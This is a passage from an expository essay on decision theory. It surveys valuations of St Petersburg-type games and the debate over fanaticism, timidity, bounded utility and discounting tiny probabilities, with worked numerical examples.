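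Colyvan's method can compare the Petrograd and St Petersburg games because both use the same tosses. If they use different coins, the differences in Petrograd's favour add up to infinity and those against it add up to minus infinity, so the total is undefined, even though each game's prizes and their probabilities are unchanged. The method also fails when a prize includes a further ticket. Martin Peterson's Leningradskij game adds a free St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on the second toss, and his Leningrad game adds one if it comes on the third. Leningradskij's bonus is twice as likely, but comparing the two games again means subtracting infinity from infinity.

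The natural repair, looking only at the chances of each prize, causes problems that Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, using a result of Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Lottery $W$ creates 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Lotteries $X$ and $Y$ each create 1, 3, 7, ... lives with the same probabilities, so $W$ stochastically dominates both. Now suppose the outcomes depend on the number $n$ of the first toss to land heads and on one extra coin.

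| Lottery | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | $2^n$ | $2^n$ |
| $X$ | $1$ | $2^{n+1}-1$ |
| $Y$ | $2^{n+1}-1$ | $1$ |
| $X$ and $Y$ together | $2^{n+1}$ | $2^{n+1}$ |

Running $W$ both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than running $X$ here and $Y$ there, since $W$ is better in each place. But both plans create $2^{n+1}$ lives in every case. Anyone who ranks such lotteries by the number of lives must therefore deny either that stochastic dominance makes a lottery better, or that we can compare two local options without considering the distant galaxy. Colyvan's rule departs from stochastic dominance, because it does not rank $W$ against $X$.

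Kenny Easwaran (2008) proposed a value for the Pasadena game that does not depend on the order in which its payoffs are summed. If a player fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, her average payoff will almost certainly be close to $\ln 2$. He calls this value a weak expectation, after the weak law of large numbers. It makes the Pasadena game worth about 0.69 and the Altadena game about 1.69. These prices are fair only if she commits to the number of plays, because a player who may stop at any time can almost certainly make any profit she wants, at any fixed price per play. The proposal gives the St Petersburg game no finite value, since average winnings keep growing as she plays more. It also relies on repeated play, which is weak support for a choice that someone will make only once.

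Ord gives these gambles infinite values that we can halve, double and compare. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many infinite ones, and treats the running totals of an endless sum as a single number. The totals 1, 2, 3, ... represent the number $\omega$, and 2, 4, 6, ... represent $2\omega$. For the St Petersburg game, he adds the contributions of the prizes in order of size. The total up to a prize of $N$ is $\log_2N$ rounded down, so the game is worth $\lfloor\log_2\omega\rfloor$, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. An endless life with 1 unit of utility a day would be worth $\omega$. Any ordinary positive chance of that life, however small, is better than the St Petersburg game, so Ord has to give up continuity or restate it with infinitely small probabilities.

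This method does not always rank Petrograd above St Petersburg. If we count only prizes of at most 1,024 units and weight each by its probability, the St Petersburg game has ten prizes totalling 10, while the Petrograd game has nine totalling 9.998. Raising the limit to 1,025 units increases Petrograd's total to 10.999 and leaves St Petersburg's at 10. The order keeps switching as the limit rises, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreal numbers.

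Ord suggests adding up the outcomes from the unluckiest to the luckiest instead. Petrograd then stays ahead. But a half chance of the St Petersburg game no longer has exactly half the game's value, because its total is 4.5 instead of 5 at the point where the game's total is 10. This version also respects stochastic dominance, so by Russell's argument it must sometimes let a distant galaxy affect a local choice.

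| Comparison | Colyvan | Easwaran | Ord, adding by size of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd above St Petersburg | Yes, if they use the same tosses | No value for either | Depends on an arbitrary choice |
| Altadena above Pasadena | Yes, if they use the same tosses | Yes | Yes |
| St Petersburg above a half chance of it | Yes, if they use the same tosses | No value for either | Yes |
| Leningradskij above Leningrad | No verdict | No value for either | Yes |

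None of these proposals solves Lin's problem. Ord concedes that, by his method, she should be willing to trade a sure outcome worth $\lfloor\log_2\omega\rfloor$ for a St Petersburg ticket, knowing that she will end up with a finite prize and regret it. His best guess is that, when infinities are involved, we have to abandon the principle she violates. He also thinks it would be rash to change how we value finite outcomes to keep infinities out of the theory. That is a fair reply to someone who would limit utility only because the sums diverge, but it does not address gambles with enormous finite expected utility. If the St Petersburg game ends after at most a million tosses, its expected utility is exactly 1 million units, and an expected utility maximiser should give up a sure 999,999 units to play it, despite a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4.

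## Small chances of enormous value

The St Petersburg game that stops after a million tosses has a finite expected utility, so infinite sums are not the source of the problem. The same problem arises with a single prize. Suppose a donor has 2,000 dollars to give. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research on running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making an enormous number of happy lives possible. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* calls this choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first suggested computing with positronium. In the original wager the number of lives is infinite, but a large enough finite number raises the same problem. If the chance of success is 1 in $10^{100}$, a donor who maximises expected lives should fund the research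 as long as success would bring more than $10^{100}$ lives, even though it will almost certainly fail and someone she could have saved will die.

### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and any finite value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ such that

$$(V \text{ with probability } \varepsilon,\ \text{otherwise } 0)\;\succ\;(v \text{ for certain}).$$

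We first fix the small chance $\varepsilon$ and the value $v$ of the sure good, then look for a large enough prize, with no limit on its size. For someone who maximises expected value, any prize worth more than $v/\varepsilon$ is large enough. Someone with log utility needs far more. She would give up a certain doubling of her wealth for a one-in-1,000 chance of a larger fortune only if that fortune multiplied her wealth by more than $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. But some fortune is always large enough, so she is a fanatic about money too. An expected utility maximiser avoids fanaticism only if her utility has an upper limit.

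Acting on a small probability can be sensible without being fanatical. Russell describes Kayla, who has a slight cough and stays away from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. The cough is probably an allergy, so her sacrifice is probably pointless, but it is still sensible given what COVID-19 could do to him. Kayla might refuse to make the same sacrifice to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of any harm, however great. She would then reject the negative form of fanaticism, which holds that for any sure loss and any probability, however small, some larger loss is so bad that we should accept the sure loss to avoid that chance of it.

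In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If his confidence falls in proportion as the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. This is a good reply to the mugger, but it doesn't answer fanaticism, which concerns prizes that grow while their probability stays the same.

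### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, even though fanaticism seems absurd. Their argument does not assume expected utility theory. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 0.999, and otherwise nothing. If she accepts, he offers 100 years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and so on.

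| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | $10^{1{,}000}$ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | $10^{10{,}000}$ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | about 2 in $10^{22}$ |

Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only a tenth of 1 per cent, so refusing seems timid. But after 50,000 trades, she has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

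The numbers 10 and 0.999 are only an example. Write $(x,p)$ for a payoff $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Suppose that whatever ticket she holds, some larger payoff would make up for multiplying its probability by 0.999. The devil can then offer a series of tickets, each better than the one before:

$$(x_0,1)\prec(x_1,0.999)\prec(x_2,0.999^2)\prec\cdots\prec(x_n,0.999^n).$$

With enough trades, the final probability is as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The same argument works for any sure payoff, so the result is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The only ways to avoid it are to deny transitivity or to accept what they call timidity, the view that at some point no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. Defining "slight" more strictly does not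 help, because the devil can offer more trades. If each trade multiplied the probability by 0.999999, he would need about 50 million trades instead of 50,000.

A similar argument applies to years of suffering. Timidity about suffering means sometimes refusing to swap a chance of an enormous amount of it for a slightly higher chance of a much smaller amount. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about happy years, because each further year of misery does not seem less bad than the one before.

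### What each answer costs

Someone who denies transitivity can accept that every trade is an improvement and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could then charge her to swap the last ticket for the first and start again, much as the dean did with the academic whose preferences among three posts were circular.

A timid person has to refuse at least one trade, and other cases make her refusal look worse. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people the other time. This looks like a great improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving $10^{1{,}003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody. If she thinks this final plan is no better than the original,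 she must reject one of the changes, even though, when the plan works, that change saves ten times as many people 99 times in 100 and only one fewer the other time.

Beckstead and Thomas add that an expected utility maximiser whose utility has an upper limit must sometimes be extremely cautious even when no probability is small. Suppose a woman will get either 10 billion happy years or an hour of misery, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and that 10 billion happy years is already close to the best possible result. She could raise the prize to $10^{80}$ happy years by lengthening the misery by one second. If the extra years can add almost nothing to her utility, she should decline.

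Fanaticism has its own problems. Even without assuming expected utility, we can use it to construct a game that, like the St Petersburg game, is better than every prize it can give. Fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite good, because the same chance of some large enough finite prize would already be better, and an infinite reward is at least as good as that prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a wonderful but finite utopia. If its people were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for an infinite reward instead. They would continue even as they grew more certain that none exists, as long as they were not completely certain.

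People who reject fanaticism may find it hard to avoid if they are unsure which moral theory is true. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to such a person, with moral theories in place of people. They assume that she and all the theories she takes seriously follow expected utility, and that she accepts whatever the theories unanimously recommend. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each. If one of their functions has no upper limit, hers has none either, so even the slightest credence in a fanatical theory makes her fanatical too. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely. The result may therefore count against combining moral theories by expected utility as much as it counts in favour of fanaticism.

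### Trade-offs and scale

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, because the alternatives are worse. He doubts our intuitions about small probabilities, and has some evidence. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes show that people often treat small risks as if they were zero. They are weaker evidence that we misjudge Dyson's Wager, since people may reject it after taking full account of the odds.

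Wilkinson's case for fanaticism assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of everything in it, that rankings are transitive, and that one lottery is better than another if it stochastically dominates it. He first adds Minimal Tradeoffs, the premise that some fixed percentage decrease in probability can always be offset by a large enough increase in value. The devil's series of trades then leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that his opponents may reject Minimal Tradeoffs, so he offers another argument that does not rely on it.

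That argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply all the values in both by the same positive number. Suppose a woman would not give up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large. If she would give up saving one person for the same chance of saving $10^{15}$ people, Scale Independence requires her to give up saving 1,000 people for that chance of saving $10^{18}$, which she has refused to do.

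To be consistent, she would have to keep any sure benefit, even a moment's relief from a headache, rather than trade it for a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize. There must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than the smallest benefit at the higher one. Otherwise a series of small steps would again lead from the sure benefit to the one-in-a-billion chance. Wilkinson finds it absurd to be so sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and points out that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to act on them.

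She would do better to reject Scale Independence. Wilkinson defends it partly by arguing that total value has no natural unit, so we could write 1,000 where we had written 1. But relabelling the same outcome is different from saving 999 more people. Lives come in natural units, and a world with nobody in it is a natural zero. Someone can therefore consistently think that every life is worth the same and be more cautious when more lives are at stake.

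### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Suppose a woman is cautious in this way because her utility for a world with $x$ million good lives is $x/(x+1)$, which never reaches 1. She can create 1 million lives for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating 100 million. Stranger still, her choice depends on how many people live or have lived elsewhere.

| Good lives elsewhere | Utility gained from the sure million | Expected utility gained from the gamble |
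|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.099 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000010 | 0.0000091 |

She should choose the sure million if nobody has lived elsewhere, but gamble if there have been a billion good lives in ancient Egypt or another galaxy, even though her choice doesn't affect those lives. So she might have to study Egyptology before making a decision about the present. To rule this out, Wilkinson proposes Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known outcome to two lotteries does not change their ranking.

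Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a related problem when the background is uncertain. Suppose a distant galaxy contains $n$ good lives with probability $p$, whatever we do. A small local project would create $n$ lives with probability $q$, in a case where the galaxy is empty. A large project would create $N$ lives with probability $p$, in the case where the galaxy is full.

| | Probability $p$ | Probability $q$ | Otherwise |
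|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the small project | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |
| Total with the large project | $n+N$ | 0 | 0 |

Let $N$ be a trillion times $n$, and let $p$ be a trillion times $q$. The large project is then obviously better, because it would create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But in terms of total lives, choosing it means giving up a $p+q$ chance of $n$ lives for a slightly smaller chance, $p$, of many more. Timidity implies that in some such cases the large project is not better.

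Wilkinson takes the problem of an uncertain background further. Suppose someone accepts Background Independence but denies that a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. She is also unsure how much value there was in the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and half of the probability lies more than 1 billion lives from the centre. With this background added to both options, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure thing if its prize is large enough.

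Saving 1,000 lives for sure lifts the total past a given level only if the background falls short of that level by 1,000 or less, which is very unlikely when the background is so widely spread. Winning the gamble would lift the total past that level from almost any starting point. The gamble is therefore at least as likely as the sure option to reach any given level of total value.

She must now say that the gamble is better. Yet she knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly what happened there, she would conclude, whatever she found, that the gamble is not better. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and considers it the strongest reason to accept fanaticism. Lin had a similar problem with her St Petersburg ticket, which she valued more than any result she could learn it had.

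### The same principles turned against fanaticism

Lin's problem suggests that fanatics will struggle to use this objection, and Russell proves that they cannot use it in its general form. The objection relies on a principle he calls Negative Reflection: if one lottery would not be better than another given any possible answer to some question, then it is not better now. Suppose two St Petersburg games are played with different coins, and 1 unit is added to every prize in the second. The second game stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But once we learn what the second game has paid, a fanatic who maximises expected utility will value the unplayed first game above that finite prize, whatever it is. By Negative Reflection, the second game is then not better.

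Russell shows that any form of fanaticism leads to a similar contradiction. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance has to give up either fanaticism or Negative Reflection, so the premises of the Indology Objection cannot all be true.

Negative Reflection also has trouble with everyday choices. Suppose neither a mountain hike nor a night at the theatre is better than the other, even if one comes with a free sticker. One lottery gives the hike and a sticker on heads, and the theatre on tails. Another gives the theatre on heads and the hike on tails. The first lottery is better, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the theatre and might add a sticker. Yet it is not better given either heads or tails.

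The argument from distant galaxies has a similar weakness. In its general form, it relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same distant lottery to two local ones never changes their ranking. As Russell's lotteries $W$, $X$ and $Y$ showed, this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of lives matters. A version restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes is consistent with dominance and still leads to fanaticism, but Russell asks what reason we could have for accepting it that would not also support the general version.

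One possible answer is that infinite lotteries cause trouble for nearly every principle, so a principle's failure in infinite cases is only weak evidence against its finite version. This answer helps the galaxies argument, which needs only three cases, but not the Indology Objection, which depends on a background with no worst case. If there were a worst case, the sure 1,000 lives would improve it and a losing gamble would not, so the gamble could not dominate. The galaxies argument is therefore the better argument for fanaticism.

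Opponents of fanaticism can keep full Separability if they deny that more good lives in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. Suppose the value of each galaxy has an upper limit and we add the two values together. Then what happens in one galaxy never affects how we should rank options in the other, and fanaticism is false because the total is limited too. The drawback is that many more people could be born in a thriving galaxy and add almost no value. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies to Russell and to Zachary Goodsell, who had raised similar objections, and maintains that the Egyptology argument is still compelling.

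### Small changes in middling probabilities

Few real choices are between a certainty and a long shot. A voter's candidate may already have a 50 per cent chance of winning, which her vote would raise very slightly. A donor may be able to reduce a substantial risk of extinction very slightly. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that people who find fanaticism absurd should also object to giving up a sure good for these tiny changes in probability. He calls the resulting view General Anti-Fanaticism. Under this view, a rational agent must prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better that outcome is and whatever the initial probabilities were.

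This view leads to circular preferences. Suppose a woman would always rather gain one happy year for certain than replace a one-in-1,000 chance of some outcome with the same chance of a better one, however much better. She will draw one of 1,000 equally likely tickets, each worth 1,001 happy years. A dealer offers her a series of swaps.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Tickets 4 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
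| At the start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| After 1 swap | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| After 2 swaps | 2 | 2 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| After 3 swaps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,004 |
| After 1,000 swaps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

She accepts the first swap because of how she compares two ways of improving a third lottery, in which ticket 1 is worth nothing and every other ticket is worth 1,001 years. Adding a year to every ticket produces the lottery the dealer is offering. Raising ticket 1 to 1,001 years produces the lottery she already has, but helps only if ticket 1 is drawn, which is a one-in-1,000 chance. She prefers the extra year, so she swaps. The same reasoning applies to every swap, and after 1,000 of them she is certain to get one year less than she had at the start.

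The proof assumes only that preferences should not run in a circle, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that every outcome could be improved. Wilkinson's arguments rest on much stronger premises. A more realistic threshold would make the circle longer. Someone who ignores shifts in probability smaller than 1 in $10^{15}$ would complete it only after at least $10^{15}$ swaps, so a dealer could hardly exploit her, but Tarsney still considers the circle a serious problem. Bounded utility meets all three assumptions, so it cannot satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism either.

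Tarsney recommends a middle position rather than fanaticism. It allows an agent to have no preference between a sure good and a minute chance of something much better. She may then accept a swap without having preferred it beforehand, as long as she treats each choice as settling her preference from then on. She could make 999 swaps but would have to refuse the last, because it would leave her certain to be worse off than at the start. This avoids the circle but prevents little of the harm, since she would stop with 999 tickets worth 999 years each and one worth 2,000, and would almost certainly end up two years worse off. Tarsney concedes that making so many swaps may be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational.

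She also counts as timid in the devil's game by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because at some point she no longer considers the next ticket better than the one she has. Every position in the debate requires rejecting something plausible.

| Position | What its defenders must give up |
|---|---|
| Fanaticism | Negative Reflection, if they accept stochastic dominance |
| Timidity | Minimal Tradeoffs, and either Separability for finite lotteries or the claim that gains in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another |
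| Intransitive rankings | Transitivity |
| General Anti-Fanaticism | The ban on circular preferences |
| Tarsney's middle position | Completeness, as well as the costs of timidity |

### Minute probabilities and risks of several per cent

The debate matters most for calculations like one that Tarsney quotes from Bostrom. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation spread across the stars could support at least $10^{52}$ human lives in digital form. If we give this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in $10^{20}$ is worth $10^{30}$ lives in expectation. (Bostrom gives the equivalent of $10^{20}$ lives, less than his numbers imply.) By this reasoning, such a reduction would be worth more than a certainty of saving everyone now alive. The conclusion depends entirely on a minute change in probability, so someone who rejects fanaticism has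 grounds to resist it.

A 5 per cent risk of extinction is higher than the chance of throwing a double six with two dice. For a population of 8 billion, it amounts to 400 million expected deaths, before counting any later generations. A government that could reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would not need to be fanatical to think this worth a large sacrifice. But an individual donor who could reduce the same risk by only one part in a trillion faces Tarsney's question, because her contribution changes the probability so little.

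A tiny probability can also affect the calculation through the value of the future. Suppose a policy would remove a 5 per cent risk of extinction but would certainly kill 1 billion people. If we count only people now alive, the policy would kill more people than it would be expected to save, so we should reject it. Now suppose there is also a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance that survival leads to $10^{52}$ further lives. This adds $5\times10^{30}$ expected lives in favour of the policy, so it now looks overwhelmingly good. The risk of extinction is 5 per cent in both calculations, but in the second the recommendation depends on a future that is almost certain not to happen.

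## Two ways to avoid extreme gambles: bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

There are two ways to keep a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of a vast future from deciding whether to adopt a policy that would kill a billion people. One is to put an upper limit on utility, so that the future counts for less than the number of lives in it suggests. Cramer set such a limit when he counted every prize above $2^{24}$ ducats as equal. The other is to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

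### A ceiling on utility

A simple bounded function of the number $x$ of good lives is

$$u(x)=1-e^{-x/k}.$$

Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it, and $k$ determines how quickly the curve flattens. The table uses a $k$ of 10 billion lives.

| Good lives | Utility | Value of one more life (first life = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.095 | 0.90 |
| 10 billion | 0.632 | 0.37 |
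| 50 billion | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 100 billion | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 1 trillion | 1, less $4\times10^{-44}$ | $4\times10^{-44}$ |

The first billion lives count almost in full. After 50 billion, another life counts less than 1 per cent as much as the first, and after a trillion it counts for almost nothing.

Since no prize has a utility of 1 or more, a chance $p$ of any prize has an expected utility below $p$. Saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of about 1 in 10 million, so it is better than any gamble with a smaller chance of success than that. Dyson's Wager, with its 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of success, is worse than saving even one life for certain. A St Petersburg game that creates $2^n$ lives is worth only about 33 lives. Bounded utility also limits the trades the dying woman makes with the devil. If her utility for $x$ happy years is $1-e^{-x/100}$, she makes three trades and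 refuses the fourth, which leaves her with a 99.7 per cent chance of 1,000 years.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that a rational agent's utility should have a limit because avoiding the St Petersburg paradox requires one. This argument doesn't help in choosing the limit. The philosopher Petra Kosonen notes in the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a very high limit still permits choices that seem fanatical. If $k$ were $10^{40}$ lives, a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of Bostrom's $10^{52}$ lives would be worth as much as $10^{20}$ lives for certain. A defender of bounded utility therefore has to choose $k$ by deciding which long shots to refuse, and cannot then cite the resulting utility function as independent support for refusing them.

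### Near the ceiling

The last column of the table also gives the largest risk of total loss that an agent would accept, however large the prize. If she is sure of 100 billion good lives, she will refuse a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing them all, even if success would bring $10^{50}$ lives.

Many people would agree with her, because she already has something wonderful to lose. But she is just as cautious when no lives are guaranteed. If two gambles would each leave no lives on failure, she prefers a 90.01 per cent chance of 100 billion lives to a 90 per cent chance of $10^{50}$, even though the second future would be $10^{39}$ times as large.

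Bounded utility can also conflict with people's interests. Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), shows that it sometimes favours prospects that are better for no one and worse for some, if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a trillion people are in danger and a rescuer has two plans.

| Plan | Who survives | Each person's chance | Expected utility |
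|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | all 1 trillion on heads, nobody on tails | 50% | 0.50 |
| Draw lots | 10 billion people picked at random | 1% | 0.63 |

With a $k$ of 10 billion, the rescuer draws lots, even though all trillion people would want her to toss the coin. The health minister who saved 1,000 people for certain also worsened everyone's prospects. She could have avoided this by being a little less cautious, but any agent whose utility has a ceiling will make the same kind of choice if the population is large enough, whatever the shape of her utility curve.

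She might reply that drawing lots at least ensures that humanity survives. That is a good reason to draw lots if the survivors will have descendants, or if extinction is bad in itself. But then she should include the descendants and the badness of extinction in the value of each outcome. Neither shows that the value of saving people has an upper limit.

### A floor as well

A ceiling on utility doesn't limit how much disasters count. If we count miserable lives as negative, the function $1-e^{-x/k}$ falls faster and faster below zero as their number grows. With a $k$ of 10 billion, a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of 470 billion miserable lives outweighs a near certainty of the best possible future. To avoid this negative form of fanaticism, utility needs a floor too. We can add one by flipping the curve for bad outcomes, so that a world with $y$ more miserable lives than good ones has a utility of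 $-(1-e^{-y/k})$.

When utility is near its lower bound, further disasters hardly matter. In a world with a net total of 100 billion miserable lives, preventing another million would count for less than 1/20,000 as much as it would if the net total were near zero. The agent also becomes reckless. Suppose a gamble has a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing all this misery, and otherwise makes it a thousand times as great. She should take it, because utility is already so close to its lower bound that the worse outcome would barely reduce it.

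If her utility has both a ceiling and a floor, her choices also depend on lives that she cannot affect. A ceiling alone need not have this result. With the exponential curve, adding the same known number of lives to every option shrinks all the differences in utility by the same factor, so her ranking of the options stays the same. Wilkinson's Egyptology example therefore does not apply to that curve. But only straight lines and exponential curves preserve the ranking in this way, and neither kind has both a ceiling and a floor.

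Suppose the agent must choose between 1 billion extra good lives for certain and an even chance of 2 billion. She prefers the certain billion if the rest of the world is good on balance, and the gamble if the rest is very bad.

### Buffon's threshold and its successors

The other proposal keeps the utilities unchanged and changes the probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon argued that some outcomes are so improbable that we should treat them as "morally impossible". To find a threshold, he considered a healthy man of 56, who does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours. According to mortality tables, the odds against his death were 10,189 to 1, so Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. In the St Petersburg game, ignoring anything less likely leaves only the first thirteen prizes, and the ticket is worth 13 dollars.

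The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon infers what people should ignore from what they do ignore. His own example also shows the danger of ignoring small probabilities. If the man's daily risk of dying stays the same, he has about a 3.5 per cent chance of dying within a year, but if he considers only one day at a time, he will never see a reason to make a will.

Nicholas Smith gave the idea a different basis in 2014. In decision theory, we already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that no rule can demand infinite precision, so an agent may also ignore outcomes whose probabilities are close enough to zero. How close depends on the decision, and the agent raises the remaining probabilities so that they still add up to 1. But Smith's argument only permits agents to ignore small probabilities and doesn't require them to. As the encyclopedia points out,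 someone who takes them into account and pays a fortune for a St Petersburg ticket has not broken his rule.

Bradley Monton defended discounting small probabilities in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (2019). In the simplest version that Kosonen describes in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an agent should assume that very improbable outcomes will not happen and then maximise expected utility as usual. This rules out Dyson's Wager and the mugger's offer.

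Ignoring small probabilities helps the dying woman much less. With Buffon's threshold and no limit on her utility, she accepts 9,205 of the devil's trades and refuses the next, which would take her chance of survival below 1 in 10,000. By then she is almost certain to die that night. A lower threshold would let her make more trades. A threshold high enough to stop her while she has a good chance of living would also make her ignore ordinary dangers.

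### Shuffled cards and floods

A rule that ignores every improbable outcome would ignore every possible result of shuffling a pack of cards. A pack of 52 cards has about $8\times10^{67}$ possible orders, and each is far less probable than any threshold Buffon had in mind, yet every shuffle produces one of them.

Smith can answer that the threshold varies from case to case, so it should be lower for cards. But the same difficulty affects ordinary risks. Suppose a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood this year, which is above Buffon's threshold. If the council lists a separate outcome for each minute in which the flood might begin, each outcome has a probability of about 1 in 500 million, and the council ignores them all. It could avoid this by grouping floods that do the same damage. However, if the flood is equally likely to kill any number of people from 100,001 to 200,000, each death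 toll again has a tiny probability.

The rule can even favour an option that is certain to turn out no better than another. Two tickets depend on the same coin toss, and both pay nothing on tails. On heads, one pays 100 dollars, and the other pays 100 dollars plus a bonus equally likely to be any whole number of cents from 1 to 1,000,000. Each prize on the bonus ticket therefore has a probability of 1 in 2 million. Someone who ignores these outcomes one by one is left with only tails, so she considers the bonus ticket worthless and would pay almost 50 dollars to exchange it for the worse one.

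Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that Smith's principle leads to excessive risks. Combined with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts, it implies that an agent will sometimes take an arbitrarily large risk for an arbitrarily small reward. For example, suppose someone earns a cent each time she accepts a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. If she ignores the danger each time, she will keep going, and 20,000 repetitions would give her a 63 per cent chance of dying and earn her at most 200 dollars. She should consider the series as a whole, but then she needs a rule for deciding which risks to group together.

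Another approach is to ignore only what we know will not happen. Pascal may know that the mugger is lying, whatever probability he would give the mugger's story if pressed. This avoids a fixed probability threshold, but it needs an account of when we know such things. Low probability is not enough, because every order of a shuffled deck is very improbable, yet a card player cannot know of each order that it will not come up, since one of them must.

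### Trimming the extremes

Kosonen considers several ways to repair the rule. One uses improbable outcomes only to break ties. This lets the agent choose the better of two options that differ only in an event she would otherwise ignore. It does not help with the bonus ticket, because the naive rule values the two tickets differently, so they are not tied.

A second way to fix the rule is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. We then face the same problem of how finely to divide the states, because we can describe the circumstances of a flood in as much detail as its effects.

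A more promising version is tail discounting. The agent orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignores the worst and the best, each up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 10,000. She maximises expected utility over what remains. Dividing an outcome into many equally good parts makes no difference, because its total probability stays the same. The bonus ticket also ranks well ahead. If she uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, she never prefers a ticket to one that stochastically dominates it.

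However, someone who ignores sufficiently small probabilities violates independence. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount and prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1 million dollars to a sure 100 dollars. Now suppose she gets the option she chooses only if a wheel stops on green, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Her chance of the million falls to 1 in 20,000, so she ignores it and prefers the 1 in 20 chance of 100 dollars.

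A dealer can exploit her as he exploited Clara. She holds a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the wheel stops on green. Before the spin, she pays him 1 dollar not to offer her the chance of a million in exchange for the ticket if green comes up. Kosonen considers such money pumps a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

### A million people with a key each

Discounting small probabilities can also go wrong when everyone does it. Suppose a dam is about to burst and will drown a million people. A million citizens elsewhere each have a key that takes a minute to try, and exactly one key opens the gate that would release the water safely. Each citizen has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the disaster. If they all ignore that chance, the million people drown, although the citizens would certainly have saved them if everyone had tried their key.

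The result does not depend on having exactly one right key. If each citizen had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, together they would have a 63 per cent chance of preventing the flood. Each one-minute attempt would still save about 0.63 lives on average.

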